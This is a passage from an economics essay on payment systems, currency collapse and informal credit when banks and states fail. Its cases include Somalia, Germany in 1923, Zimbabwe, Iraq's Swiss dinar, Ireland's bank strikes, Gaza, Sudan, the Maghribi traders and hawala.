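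Mobile money did not fully replace the notes. About 87% of Somalis use it, according to the central bank governor's figures in Garowe Online's *Somalia’s Currency Crisis Exposes Failures in Central Bank Leadership* (2026), but many families in the camps did not understand it or had no dollars to put into it. A trader in central Somalia told Radio Ergo (2022) that mobile money did not allow payments under a dollar, and that life came to a standstill when the network failed. If that minimum still applied in 2026, the smallest possible payment rose from 3 cents to a dollar. Food, medicine and fares became more expensive after the refusal, and a small bag of powdered milk more than doubled in price, according to Arbiterz's *Somalia's currency collapse leaves traders, commuters struggling as dollar use expands*.

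The government plans to issue new shillings through a currency board, which holds enough foreign reserves to exchange its notes for dollars at a fixed rate. Dollars would continue to circulate alongside the shillings. As of November 2026 the governor had given no launch date, and officials had said in the spring that the reform was still about $40 million short. allAfrica's *Somalia's Upper House Approves Amendments to Central Bank Law* (2026) reported that the upper house of parliament approved amendments to the central bank law by 27 votes to none on 1 December. The central bank had said in its annual report that the amendments before parliament included the currency board.

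Passing a law may be easier than getting people to accept the new notes. WardheerNews' *Can Somalia Have One Currency When It Cannot Agree* (2026) points out that several regional states are in dispute with Mogadishu and much of the countryside is outside its control, so people cannot assume that the notes will be accepted everywhere. Koning argued against a new paper currency in 2017 because people who have switched to dollars rarely switch back. He thought Somalia would do better to mint small dollar coins, as Panama does.

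### Germany, 1923

In a hyperinflation, the issuer survives but issues far too much money. Germany's government was already covering much of its spending with loans from the central bank, the Reichsbank, when French and Belgian troops occupied the industrial Ruhr in January 1923. The government then supported workers who refused to cooperate with the occupation, and the Reichsbank printed the money to pay for it. A dollar cost 4.2 marks before the First World War, about 18,000 in January 1923 and 4.2 trillion on 20 November 1923.

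Germans ran short of cash because prices rose faster than the presses could print. Towns, railways and companies issued their own notes, known as *Notgeld*, or emergency money. Notes denominated in paper marks lost value as quickly as the mark, and their issuers gained at the holders' expense, much as in Somalia. Other issuers promised a value in gold or dollars, and some in rye or wood. The government also issued a dollar-linked loan in denominations small enough to spend. Germans were therefore pricing and paying in stable units before they had a stable national currency.

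That currency, the Rentenmark, appeared on 15 November 1923, at a rate of one to a trillion paper marks. Its issuer, the new Rentenbank, held a mortgage on German farms and businesses, but noteholders could exchange their notes only for interest-bearing bonds, not for the mortgaged property. The prison camp's Bully Mark failed even though its backing was arguably better.

The Rentenmark's advantage was that its issuer kept to a lending limit. The Rentenbank could lend the government no more than 1.2 billion Rentenmarks, and it refused when ministers asked for more in December. The Reichsbank stopped lending to the government on the day the new notes came out. The economist Thomas Sargent, in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982), attributes the recovery to these limits on lending, together with the spending cuts and higher taxes that made them believable. He notes that the quantity of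 money kept growing quickly for months after prices had stopped rising. People were willing to hold more notes because they expected them to keep their value, so ending the inflation required changing how much money people expected to be issued in future.

### Zimbabwe, 2008 and 2009

Zimbabwe's central bank also printed money to pay for government spending, but the country recovered by giving up its own currency. Official statistics stopped at July 2008, when annual inflation was 231 million percent. *On the Measurement of Zimbabwe's Hyperinflation* (Hanke and Kwok, 2009) estimates inflation after that date from an exchange rate, calculated by dividing the Harare share price of the insurer Old Mutual by its London share price. It puts inflation in mid-November 2008 at 79.6 billion percent a month, with prices doubling about every 25 hours.

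Zimbabwe's central bank removed ten zeros from the currency in August 2008, but this did not help, and by January 2009 it was issuing a note for 100 trillion Zimbabwe dollars, worth about US$30. Dollarization, the replacement of a local currency by a foreign one, began before it was government policy. Zimbabweans had been switching to US dollars and South African rand, at first illegally. In September 2008 the central bank licensed some shops to sell for foreign currency, and at the end of January 2009 the government let everyone do so. It suspended the Zimbabwe dollar that April.

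Inflation ended almost at once because the government could not print US dollars. Prices in dollars fell slightly during 2009. But people who earned nothing abroad and had no relatives sending money found dollars hard to get, and some villagers paid a mission hospital in peanuts and chickens.

Everyone was short of small change. US coins are heavy for their value, so hardly anybody imported them, and the smallest US note was worth more than many of the things people wanted to buy. Shops gave sweets, matches or credit slips instead of change, and rand coins made up part of the shortage. One-dollar notes passed through so many hands that people washed them. The central bank did not issue "bond coins", worth 1 to 25 US cents, until December 2014. These were a version of what Koning later proposed for Somalia. Shoppers distrusted them at first because they feared the return of the Zimbabwe dollar.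 Their suspicion was reasonable, because in 2016 the same bank issued notes that were officially equal to US dollars but soon traded for less.

### The Swiss dinar

In northern Iraq, people kept using a currency that its issuer had cancelled. Before the 1991 Gulf War, foreign printers made Iraq's banknotes, which people later called Swiss dinars because of where the printing plates came from. Sanctions then cut off the supply, and Saddam Hussein's government printed cruder notes at home. In May 1993 it withdrew the old 25-dinar note and gave Iraqis a short time to exchange it. People in the Kurdish region, which Baghdad no longer controlled, went on using the old notes.

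Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, compared the two currencies in a 2004 lecture, *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*. Cash in circulation in the rest of Iraq rose from 22 billion dinars at the end of 1991 to 584 billion four years later, and prices soared. In the north nobody could print more Swiss dinars, and the notes were hard to forge, so they held their value much better. No central bank backed the Swiss dinars, although the Kurdish authorities recognised them.

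A fixed supply does not fully explain the Swiss dinar's value, though. The currency rose sharply against the dollar as an American invasion became more likely, while the number of notes stayed the same or fell as they wore out. King attributes the rise to people's growing expectation that a new government in Baghdad would honour the notes. That expectation proved right in October 2003, when the occupation authorities began exchanging each Swiss dinar for 150 new dinars, and each of Saddam's for one. This is better evidence than anything from Somalia that an abandoned currency can draw value from an expected future issuer.

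### Why people accept a money

Limiting a currency's supply does more to preserve its value than to keep people accepting it. Acceptance seems to depend more on how fast the currency loses value than on how much it eventually loses. Somalis kept using notes that lost nine-tenths of their value over 17 years, because the loss in any one week was usually small. In Germany and Zimbabwe, a seller could lose so much from a day's delay that finding foreign currency was worth the trouble.

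A seller has to predict whether other people will accept a currency, and some people's acceptance matters much more than others'. A shopkeeper, for example, needs to know whether his wholesaler will take the notes. The orders of April 2026 threatened everyone who refused shillings but gave wholesalers no way to buy imports with them. An official trying to save a currency would probably do better to start with wholesalers and money changers and offer them something they can spend abroad.

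A shortage of small denominations can shut people out of trade. The George Mason summary reports that even Somalia's 1,000-shilling note was too small for large payments and too large for exact change. Dollars made small payments harder still, in both Somalia and Zimbabwe, and people who bought food in very small amounts suffered most. A stock of low-value coins would be a cheap remedy if people trusted whoever issued them.

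Paper money also wears out and has to be replaced. Traders in Gaza have refused worn banknotes even though the issuer was sound. In Somalia, forgers supplied new notes for years, but only while each note was worth more than it cost to print.

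## Payment and credit when banks close

Disputes with staff closed Ireland's main banks for three months in 1966, six and a half months in 1970 and ten weeks in 1976. The Irish pound stayed at one to one with sterling, and nobody doubted that the banks were solvent, but customers could not withdraw or transfer their deposits. *Money in an Economy without Banks* (Murphy, 1978) estimates that currency and usable deposits together fell by more than 80% each time. People kept writing cheques, knowing that the banks would not process them until the dispute ended.

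### One cheque in 1970

A cheque is an instruction to the payer's bank to transfer money to the payee. The transfer normally takes a few days, so whoever accepts a cheque lends to the payer only briefly. During the closure, banks could not make these transfers, so accepting a cheque meant lending with no repayment date.

Suppose a factory in a small town pays a worker £20 by cheque in June 1970. About a quarter of Irish workers received their pay this way. The worker now carries the risk, because he has already done the work and can't find out whether the factory has £20 in its account or how many other cheques it has written against the same balance. He accepts the cheque because he knows the factory and may otherwise get no wages.

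On Friday the worker takes the cheque to a publican, who keeps £2 for drinks and gives him £18 in notes. If the factory can't pay, the publican now stands to lose. The worker could lose too, because anyone who signs a cheque over to someone else normally has to make it good if it bounces. *The cheque republic*, a blog post by Bank of England economists Norman and Zimmerman, quotes a real publican, John Dempsey of Balbriggan, near Dublin. He was holding cheques for thousands of pounds and wasn't worried, because none had bounced after the previous strike and he turned strangers away. He supposed he had kept a few local factories going.

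The publican then has to pay his brewery. If the brewery knows the factory, he can hand over the factory's cheque, and the brewery takes on the risk. Otherwise he keeps that cheque and writes one of his own. Much like a small bank, he is now owed money by the factory and owes money to the brewery, which depends on his judgement of a factory it may never have heard of. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, describes a plumber who pays his employee by cheque. The employee may be sure that the business is sound, but as the months pass he also depends on the plumber's judgement of customers' cheques.

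The banks reopened in November and took until February 1971 to work through the backlog. If the factory has £20 in its account, whoever holds the cheque receives it; otherwise, its bank must return the cheque unpaid or lend the factory the money. The banks often lent. Their loans to the private sector rose 20.7%, from £455.6 million in February 1970 to £550.1 million in April 1971. The Central Bank of Ireland thought they had little choice, because refusing much of this credit would have disrupted the economy. By lending, the banks took over some of the risk that publicans and shopkeepers had accepted months earlier.

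Accounts differ on how many cheques travelled as far as this one. The Central Bank reported that the original payees kept most cheques until the banks reopened. Krueger thinks this understates the importance of cheques that were passed on. Nobody knows the true proportions, but if people passed on only one cheque in ten and used each of those for nine payments, passed-on cheques would account for half of all cheque payments.

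### Keeping cash moving

The publican could cash the worker's cheque only because he had notes in his till. Shops and pubs took in notes every day but could not bank them, while factories needed notes for wages and had few customers who paid in cash. Retailers therefore gave factories cash in return for cheques, the factories paid their workers, and the workers spent the notes in the shops. Krueger argues that without this credit, notes would have piled up with retailers and savers.

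Some of the credit went to strangers. Dunnes, one of Ireland's biggest chain stores, cashed cheques for people ranging from a teacher paid £45 a month to a factory cashier collecting hundreds of pounds in wages. A Dunnes official told a reporter that they had to decide as they went along.

Retailers also had commercial reasons for accepting cheques. A shop that took only cash would lose customers who had none, and would have to guard a growing stock of notes that its wholesalers did not want. A shop that also took cheques from well-known institutions could pass those cheques on, but would still lose some trade. Many shops accepted cheques from nearly everyone they knew. They kept their customers and stored less cash, but held more and more cheques they could not yet collect on.

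Moving the cash took a lot of work. *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) describes the 1966 strike from newspapers and official statistics. One supermarket chain gave large employers £60,000 a week in cash in exchange for their cheques. Batchelors, which made baked beans, had five employees travelling the country full-time to cash cheques in small amounts. Coins were a separate problem because households needed shillings for their gas meters. A shilling soon cost one shilling and threepence, a 25% premium.

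The state transport company, CIE, supplied firms with cash in 1966 but declined to distribute coins in 1970. It had found the work expensive because it had to insure the money and guard it around the clock, according to The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970*, a reprinted news report. By 1970 it could also deposit surplus cash with an American bank. The few banks still open were useful to their own customers, but they also took in notes that might otherwise have gone into factory wage packets.

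### Conditions that helped

The banks' solvency was probably the most important condition. A cheque was worth accepting because a real deposit, or a bank willing to lend, would eventually cover it. Norman and Zimmerman contrast this with Greece in 2015, where the banks closed to stop a run. They doubt that people would widely accept cheques in a country close to a financial crisis.

The public also had time to prepare. Bank staff worked short hours for two months before the 1970 closure, and customers withdrew large sums in the last few weeks. On the final day before the 1966 closure, customers withdrew an extra £10 million and queued for new cheque books. Those cheque books ran out by late June, and people began writing cheques on notepaper and billheads with threepenny stamps attached.

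The banks in dispute held about 60% of deposits in 1970. Other banks, which held around 20%, stayed open, as did the Post Office Savings Bank, although it did not offer full current accounts. Deposits at the other banks rose by 70%, or £100 million, during the closure. About 40% of those interviewed for a Central Bank survey had opened accounts at other institutions before or during the closure. Small firms and households had less access because the open banks had few branches, mainly in Dublin. These banks also refused cheques drawn on the closed ones and were wary of new customers.

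Sterling also helped, because Irish shops already accepted it at par. Tourists and exporters brought it in, and the amount circulating rose from £5 million to about £40 million, equal to a quarter of the Irish currency in circulation.

Finally, many people knew whom they were dealing with. Ireland had about 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops, and their owners had watched customers earn, spend and repay for years. This knowledge partly served as the shared record in Kocherlakota's theory of money, but each publican knew only his own regulars. Customers from elsewhere had to find someone to vouch for them or pay in cash.

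### Did Ireland manage well without banks?

Popular accounts of the bank closure are positive. Common Dreams (2015), published while the Greek banks were shut, reported that most of the cheques proved good, few firms became insolvent and imports hardly suffered. Some evidence from the time supports this. Fewer than 10% of manufacturers in the Central Bank's survey had to reduce imports because of payment problems, and the Confederation of Irish Industry heard of no firm that had to stop production during the dispute.

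Murphy's article is the classic academic source for this view, but later writers summarise its findings on retail sales differently. Norman and Zimmerman write that he found no evidence of harm to sales in 1970, while Krueger reports that Murphy found statistically significant falls in two months out of seven. Horgan and colleagues, describing all three strikes, write that sales dropped significantly below the level he estimated for normal conditions. Each summary captures part of his result, because Murphy tested sales month by month and found a statistically significant gap in only a few months. "No evidence" is too strong if Krueger's count is right. An insignificant result in a single month also can't rule out a modest loss.

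The economic cost is clearer for the 1966 strike, which closed 829 of the 836 commercial bank branches from 5 May to 5 August. National output grew by an average of 4% a year from 1961 to 1965, by 0.8% in 1966, and by at least 5.2% a year for the rest of the decade. Electricity production fell by 8.6% in May and stayed below its earlier level throughout the strike. Unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in May, to 4.1%. Retail sales fell by 0.2% in May and 1.3% in June, then recovered in July.

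Horgan and colleagues also compare the outcome with two forecasts made before the strike. The Department of Finance had expected growth of 3.8%, and a confidential projection by the Economic Research Institute had put it at 3.5%, so growth fell short by 3 and 2.7 percentage points. The shortfall was much larger for investment in buildings and equipment, which the department had expected to rise by 6.1% but which fell by 3%.

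The bank strike may not have caused the whole shortfall. More working days were lost to strikes in 1966 than in any year since 1937, and the bank dispute accounted for between 37% and 45% of them. The department had explicitly assumed no widespread industrial unrest in its forecast, so the other strikes caused part of the error. British seamen also stopped work for 47 days from 16 May, though Irish exports did better than expected.

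Still, the details fit a shortage of money and credit. Output fell further in industries that spent more on materials, and held up better in those with large stocks to draw on. Sales of clothing, hardware and other durable goods dropped more than sales of food and drink, then rebounded when the banks reopened. Vehicle sales kept rising, probably because buyers could use hire purchase from finance companies that were still open.

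Farmers suffered especially badly. Between the first and third quarters of 1966, their sales fell by 8% and their profits by 26%, although agricultural prices rose. Many livestock markets stopped operating. A cattle buyer may come from another county and owe more in an afternoon than a pub regular spends in a year, so the seller has to extend a lot of credit to someone he hardly knows. Department stores had a similar problem. One Dublin manager said he no longer sold any furniture or carpets to strangers, because the store used to wait for their cheques to clear before delivering.

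The evidence on total output is thinner for 1970. During the closure, ESRI, an Irish economic research institute, forecast growth of 2½% for the year, but a long cement strike was also holding back construction. The harm is easier to see in individual firms. One builder with ten employees said he would have had thirty without the bank strike, and he spent every Wednesday to Friday scraping together their wages. About 60% of firms had to divert staff to such tasks.

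Some trade depended on documents locked in the banks. Property sales stalled because the closed branches held the deeds, and trading in company shares in Dublin fell by perhaps a third. The Bank of Ireland's vaults also held the register of owners of certain British government bonds, so the British Treasury could not tell whom to pay. One bondholder wrote in August that he faced a court summons over his property tax because his income had not arrived. A payment substitute could not have helped him, because the Treasury needed the register to pay him.

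So Ireland kept trading, but the bank closures did noticeable economic harm. Horgan and colleagues argue that survival is a low standard for an economy that had been growing quickly, and the 1966 figures support their argument.

### How long could the cheques have lasted?

By the end of the 1970 closure, people had written roughly ten million cheques worth over £3,000 million in total, according to Norman and Zimmerman. The average cheque was for about £300, several times a teacher's monthly pay, so businesses must have accounted for most of the value. Krueger cites a Central Bank estimate equivalent to £5,000 million, almost three times the country's annual output.

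Krueger argues that the arrangement could not have gone on much longer, because debts that nobody settles keep growing. A trader who wants to meet all his obligations on the day the banks reopen needs

(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W,

where R is the value of the cheques he has received, f is the share of them that will bounce, D is his bank deposit, C is his cash, O is the overdraft he can expect and W is the value of the cheques he has written. R and W grow every month, while the deposit and the overdraft stay the same.

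Suppose a shop receives £1,000 in cheques each month, writes cheques for the same amount, and has £300 in deposits, cash and overdraft combined. If 5% of the cheques it receives are bad, it loses £50 a month and uses up the £300 in six months. If 2% are bad, the £300 lasts 15 months. The shopkeeper doesn't know which figure is right, because no cheque can bounce until the banks reopen.

A cautious shopkeeper would respond by trying to receive more in cheques than he wrote. But every cheque one person writes is received by somebody else, so traders as a group can't do this. If they all try, each one buys less, sees his own sales fall and cuts back again. They could not easily switch to cash either, because the country had only enough notes for the payments people normally made in cash.

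Ireland never reached this point, so Krueger's argument is partly a prediction. The Central Bank's survey gives it some support. About 60% of retailers either would have kept accepting cheques for only a limited time in a much longer closure or were unsure how far they would have continued. Foreign suppliers were also becoming less willing to give Irish manufacturers credit.

In 1966, traders were rejecting more cheques by June, as Krueger would expect, but retail sales recovered in July while the banks were still shut. Murphy likewise thought the difficulties mattered mainly at the start, before people had learned to cope. People may have become better at improvising while their unsettled debts grew, and three months may have been too short for the debts to become the bigger problem.

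The gross value of the cheques also overstates the danger, because much of it would have cancelled out if traders had met to net their debts, as medieval merchants did at fairs. Krueger acknowledges that people might eventually have set up their own clearing system, though he expects it would have been costly. Trade would not necessarily have collapsed, even if he is probably right that cheques could not have accumulated indefinitely.

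The losses appeared after the banks reopened. Krueger reports an abnormally high number of bankruptcies and liquidations, which is hard to reconcile with the popular account of "few insolvencies". Most firms had more bad debts than usual. In February 1971 the police were investigating 750 cases of fraud, ten times their normal load, although most involved small sums. These losses seem small compared with the value of the cheques, but the banks' new lending had prevented larger ones.

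People remembered the losses, and during the next closure, in 1976, one publican put up a banner that read "When the banks start serving booze, we will start cashing cheques". Dempsey had trusted his customers in 1970 partly because their cheques had been good in 1966. A community may find it harder to improvise a payment system a second time if people lost money the first time.

### Gaza's two kinds of shekel

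Banks in Gaza lost buildings and cash, but their customers' deposits still existed as electronic records. Gazans use the Israeli shekel and depend on Israel for new notes, because the Palestine Monetary Authority supervises their banks but does not print money. After the war began in October 2023, Israel stopped letting new notes in. Fighting destroyed bank branches and cash machines, and looters robbed others. When some branches reopened after the ceasefire of October 2025, they had no notes to pay out.

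People with wages or aid in an account had to buy cash from brokers or merchants. They transferred shekels electronically and received a smaller sum in notes. Commissions reached about 50%, so someone who transferred 1,000 shekels received about 500 in cash. In Ireland, by comparison, shops cashed cheques at face value for many of their customers. The 25% premium on shillings in 1966 was an exception, caused by demand for coins for gas meters.

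The difference probably came from how willing people were to part with notes. Irish shopkeepers had more cash than they could safely store and were often glad to exchange it for cheques. Notes came back to their tills every week, and everyone expected the banks to reopen. In Gaza the stock of notes could only shrink, through wear, loss and payments to outside suppliers, and nobody knew when new ones would arrive, so anyone with a supply of cash could charge heavily for it.

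As the notes wore out, traders began to refuse them. Repairing them became an occupation, with people taping, gluing and cleaning notes for a small fee. Somali traders had the same problem with their shillings, but the shekel's issuer was still fully functioning a few miles away.

Electronic payment avoided both the commission and the worn notes, if the seller accepted it. The UN Capital Development Fund, which promotes access to finance in poor countries, has described low-tech electronic payments in Gaza. Electronic wallets let people hold and send small sums by phone without visiting a branch. Where electricity and internet access are unreliable, more people can use wallets that need only a simple phone and a basic connection.

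A wallet payment settles at once, so the seller doesn't have to judge whether the buyer can pay, as he would with an Irish cheque. That is a great advantage, especially among people whom the war has displaced from the neighbourhoods where shopkeepers knew them. But a seller who must pay his supplier in notes still needs cash. If he accepts a transfer at face value and then pays a 40% commission to get cash, 100 shekels of sales leave him 60 for restocking. He has good reason to charge more for electronic payment or refuse it, so wallets help most when wholesalers accept them too.

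### Sudan's dependence on an app

In April 2023, war broke out in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Looters stripped bank branches in the capital, Khartoum, and many people came to rely on Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's mobile app. They used it to receive money from relatives abroad, pay shopkeepers and get cash from traders, who charged a commission. When the payer and the recipient both have accounts at the bank, it can make the payment by changing two of its own records, and neither has to visit a branch.

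A new shortage of cash made the app even more important. In late 2024 the central bank began replacing the 500- and 1,000-pound notes in army-held areas, where people had to deposit their old notes in a bank account. The RSF banned the new notes in its territory and has since backed its own bank there.

Bankak concentrated a large part of the country's payments in one company's computers. It also depended on mobile networks, which the war repeatedly cut. During a nationwide blackout in February 2024, people paid traders to use their satellite terminals so they could reach their own money. In 2026 the app itself had outages. When the network or the app is down, a customer may be unable to buy bread even with enough money in the account and a shopkeeper willing to accept a transfer.

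Where networks were down and banknotes were scarce, some people bartered. Barter requires each person to have something the other wants, so it excludes people who live on a salary or money from abroad and have no goods to trade. The Irish hardly bartered at all in 1970, which Krueger takes as evidence that people in an organised society turn to credit when money fails. That claim applies less well to Sudan, where lending to a neighbour is much riskier because either person may soon have to flee.

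### Three payment systems compared

| | What payments depended on | How they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1966 and 1970 | Solvent banks, customers whom sellers knew, and an expected end to the dispute | Unsettled cheques accumulated, and sellers turned away strangers |
| Gaza | Surviving bank records, working phones and a shrinking stock of notes | Deposits lost up to about half their value when people turned them into cash |
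| Sudan | One bank's app and the mobile network | Outages stopped payments altogether, and some people bartered |

The Irish arrangement weakened gradually because thousands of shopkeepers decided separately whom to trust, so a cautious one could refuse doubtful cheques while his neighbour still accepted them. A payment app serves strangers as easily as friends, but it stops with much less warning and fails for everyone at once.

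The two methods could partly make up for each other's weaknesses. During a short outage, a shopkeeper can write down what his regulars owe and collect by transfer when the app returns. He then gives credit for days, rather than for months as Irish publicans did. But this works only if he knows his customers, and war has driven millions of Sudanese and most Gazans away from the shopkeepers who knew them.

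## Enforcing agreements without courts

A wholesaler who delivers rice on Monday for payment on Friday needs a way to collect if the shopkeeper doesn't pay. He can sue where courts work, but elsewhere he depends on private enforcement, which means making people keep agreements through reputation, exclusion, arbitration or force. Armed men cost a lot to hire and can turn on the creditor, so relying on the debtor's wish to keep trading is usually cheaper.

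### When honesty pays

Suppose each deal earns the shopkeeper a profit of v, and keeping the rice without paying would gain him an extra g, once. Let d be the weight he puts on the next period relative to this one. It is low if he is impatient, or if he thinks that he or the wholesaler may move away, die or go bankrupt before they can trade again. His profits from all later deals are then worth

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d)

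today. If he cheats, there is a probability p that people find out and refuse to trade with him again, so he loses this sum. Otherwise he carries on as before. Cheating gains him g and costs him, on average, p times the value of his future trade, so honesty pays when

g ≤ p × d × v / (1 − d).

If v is 10 and d is 0.9, future trade is worth 90. If people are certain to find out about a default, the shopkeeper does best to pay any debt up to that amount. With only a 30% chance that they find out, the limit falls to 27. If discovery is certain but d is 0.5, the limit is 10, because future trade is worth only that much.

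The limit effectively caps credit, and a crisis can lower it in several ways at once. Shortages reduce v, d falls when people expect to flee, and p falls if the neighbours who would have spread the news have left. Temptation can also grow, as it did for the prisoners in Radford's camp who broke their bread contracts once bread became more expensive.

Exclusion also requires other traders to know who has cheated and to be willing to turn away a customer who has never cheated them.

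### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa traded across the Muslim Mediterranean through agents. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might ship pepper to an agent in Sicily, who would sell it and report the price. The merchant could not watch the sale, so the agent could understate the price or keep the money. Hundreds of the traders' letters survive because the traders left old papers in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue.

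The economic historian Avner Greif argues that these merchants, whom historians call the Maghribi traders, kept their agents honest by acting as a coalition. An agent who cheated one member could expect the others to stop hiring him too, and they would probably hear about it because members wrote to each other constantly.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) explains why a merchant would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated someone else. If no other merchant will hire the agent, he has little future business to lose by cheating again, so he is a riskier hire even if he is by nature as honest as anyone else. This reasoning holds only if merchants expect each other to shun him. If they expect only the victim to do so, the agent still has future business to protect, and the other merchants have no reason to avoid him.

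One of Greif's main examples is Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abun complained to a former associate that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in the region would go into business with him. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abun cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. People who may be innocent can evidently lose business because of a rumour, and an honest trader who fears this has less reason to count on future trade.

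Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, deny that the coalition existed. They say none of Greif's examples shows one, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, but they accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. Some of the disagreement is about individual words. Edwards and Ogilvie took a translation of one of Abun's letters to mean that his accusers had spoken in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

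Greif also finds that the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain at most four disputes over agency between Maghribis in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones. At most six of the 745 documents in the main collection are court records of trade disputes. The courts were also weak. In 1085 a trader in Alexandria heard that a partner who had avoided him for about ten years was in Fustat, and began a lawsuit against him there. Jewish courts awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments.

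A small number of lawsuits proves little by itself, as Greif acknowledges, because a court that everybody fears would also have few cases. His comparison with Genoa is more useful. A coalition should have to pay outsiders more to keep them honest, since they don't expect other members to hire them and so have less to lose by cheating. Greif finds between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 Maghribi agents and partners, or less than 2%, although the traders cooperated readily with Muslims in other kinds of business. In Genoese records from 1155 to 1164, people from outside Genoa sent or carried at least 18.3% of what went abroad through agents. About 15% of the content of the Geniza letters concerns other traders' behaviour, whereas one historian of Genoa found no gossip of this kind in thousands of sixteenth-century letters.

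I would not lean on those percentages too heavily, 

because the letters come from one synagogue's store and Maghribis wrote most of them. They do support a modest version of Greif's claim, that news about cheats travelled and cost them business. Goldberg (2012), in her book on the Geniza merchants, describes traders using both gossip and the law. Greif accepts that courts mattered too, since they recorded agreements and made misconduct public.

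The court cases also fit the honesty condition. In one, a merchant's brother had taken goods worth a very large sum to Fustat and become an alchemist's pupil, so he had a lot to gain by cheating and no longer saw his future in trade.

### A judge without police

Letters can keep a few hundred acquainted traders informed. But the Champagne fairs drew merchants from much of Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and a merchant could sell poor cloth there and never come back. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models an extreme version of this problem, in which no two traders meet twice and nobody can see how anyone else's deals turned out. Then p is zero in the honesty condition, so everybody cheats.

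Milgrom and his co-authors show that traders who never meet again can still deal honestly if each knows how his partner has behaved before. They therefore add a judge who keeps records but has no power to seize anything. Each deal goes as follows:

1. Both traders pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment, they trade honestly. Otherwise they refuse to deal.
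3. A trader whose partner cheats can complain to the judge at his own expense, but only if he paid for the check beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat may refuse, but the judge then records the debt and nobody trades with him again.

The rule about complaints gives traders a selfish reason to check. Without it, a trader might skip the check to save the fee, since punishing old offences mostly benefits other people.

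One of the paper's numerical examples, scaled so that an honest deal earns 10, shows how large a gain from cheating the system can deter. Cheating earns 70, so g is 60. The fee is 3⅓, which leaves 6⅔ per deal, and at d = 0.9 future trade on those terms is worth 60. A cheat is therefore just willing to pay damages that cost him 60. Half of that is lost in the transfer, as might happen if he had to sell land in a hurry, so the victim receives 30, just enough to cover the cost of complaining. If d were any lower, the cheat would do better to refuse to pay and give up trading. Victims would then have no reason to complain, so the judge would never learn who had cheated.

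While the system works, nobody cheats, so the fee is its only running cost. A judge might extort money by threatening to damage honest traders' reputations. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, partly because a judge's own reputation is valuable to him.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs are a poor precedent for trade without a state. The model still shows that a reliable list of defaulters can support trade between strangers even if its keeper cannot force anyone to pay.

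### Credit between Vietnamese firms

Private manufacturers in Vietnam in the mid-1990s had no credit bureaus, trade associations or contract law to rely on, according to a press release on Newswise. John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff used a survey of 259 of these firms, carried out in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997, to find out which customers the firms trusted with credit.

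McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, found that firms were more willing to give credit to customers who would struggle to find another supplier. Such a customer loses more if the supplier cuts him off, so even a supplier acting alone can punish him. Firms also gave more credit to customers they had dealt with longer and to those they had investigated beforehand.

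Suppliers also gave more credit to customers they had met through business networks. This advantage lasted even after the supplier got to know the customer, when it should have faded if networks only provided introductions. McMillan and Woodruff take this to suggest that network members also punished customers who defaulted. The inference is reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence of punishment, since networks may also have introduced better customers. The effect of long relationships is ambiguous too, because a supplier would already have dropped many of the customers who didn't pay.

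Vietnam's private sector was also growing quickly, so customers had good reason to protect their future trade. Firms in a shrinking economy would probably find credit harder to sustain, even with the same networks.

### Somali money transfer

Hawala is a way of sending money through agents who pay out first and settle with each other later. Suppose a nurse in London gives a Somali transfer company $200 for her mother in Hargeisa. A local agent pays the mother, usually within hours, and the company then owes him $200. The Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector* explains that companies rarely move cash to settle these debts. Instead, the company's clearing house can pay $200 towards a Somali trader's imports, and the trader gives the agent the same amount in Somalia. The agent can also recover the money by keeping what local customers have paid in to send abroad.

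Until one of these things happens, the agent is lending to the company. At first, companies relied on clan loyalty to build networks of agents they could trust. The larger ones later recruited across clans, which brought in more customers and profit. An agent for a big company would lose a steady flow of business if he cheated, so the company may be able to rely on him even if he belongs to another clan.

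Ercanbrack (2024), in *Differentiating Hawala Transfers in the Criminal Court*, objects that economists undervalue the role of Islamic law and commercial culture in this trust. The honesty condition can account for some of his objection. An agent who believes that cheating is a sin values it at less than the money he would take, so g is smaller. But it is hard to tell how much honesty comes from belief and how much from fear of exclusion, because both often come from the same community. Copying hawala's incentives among people without those shared norms might produce less honesty than expected.

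### Collective liability

Somalis also have a customary law, *xeer*, which clan elders apply by drawing on precedent and Islamic law. *Reforming Somali Xeer* (2024) describes how it operates alongside state courts. *Stateless Justice in Somalia* (2023) defines the diya group as a small unit whose members share responsibility for their own security and for compensating other groups when a member does harm. Members usually pay this compensation in livestock.

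Collective liability can hold people to their obligations even when they have little future in the area. Suppose a man who is about to emigrate swindles another group's trader out of goods worth 50. If his d is 0.5 and his v is 10, losing his future trade costs him only 10, so the threat of exclusion doesn't stop him. But his relatives are staying, and peaceful trade with the other group may be worth 90 to them. They would rather pay the 50 than lose that trade, and they would prefer to stop him beforehand. The victim only needs to know which group the man belongs to and doesn't have to find him.

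One weakness of the arrangement is that an offender pays little himself when his relatives cover most of the compensation. *Reforming Somali Xeer* reports a survey of elders on what share offenders pay and how the elders would handle repeat offenders in their own groups. Compensation can also fall on people who did nothing wrong. In *godobtir*, a young girl has to marry into the aggrieved clan as part of the payment.

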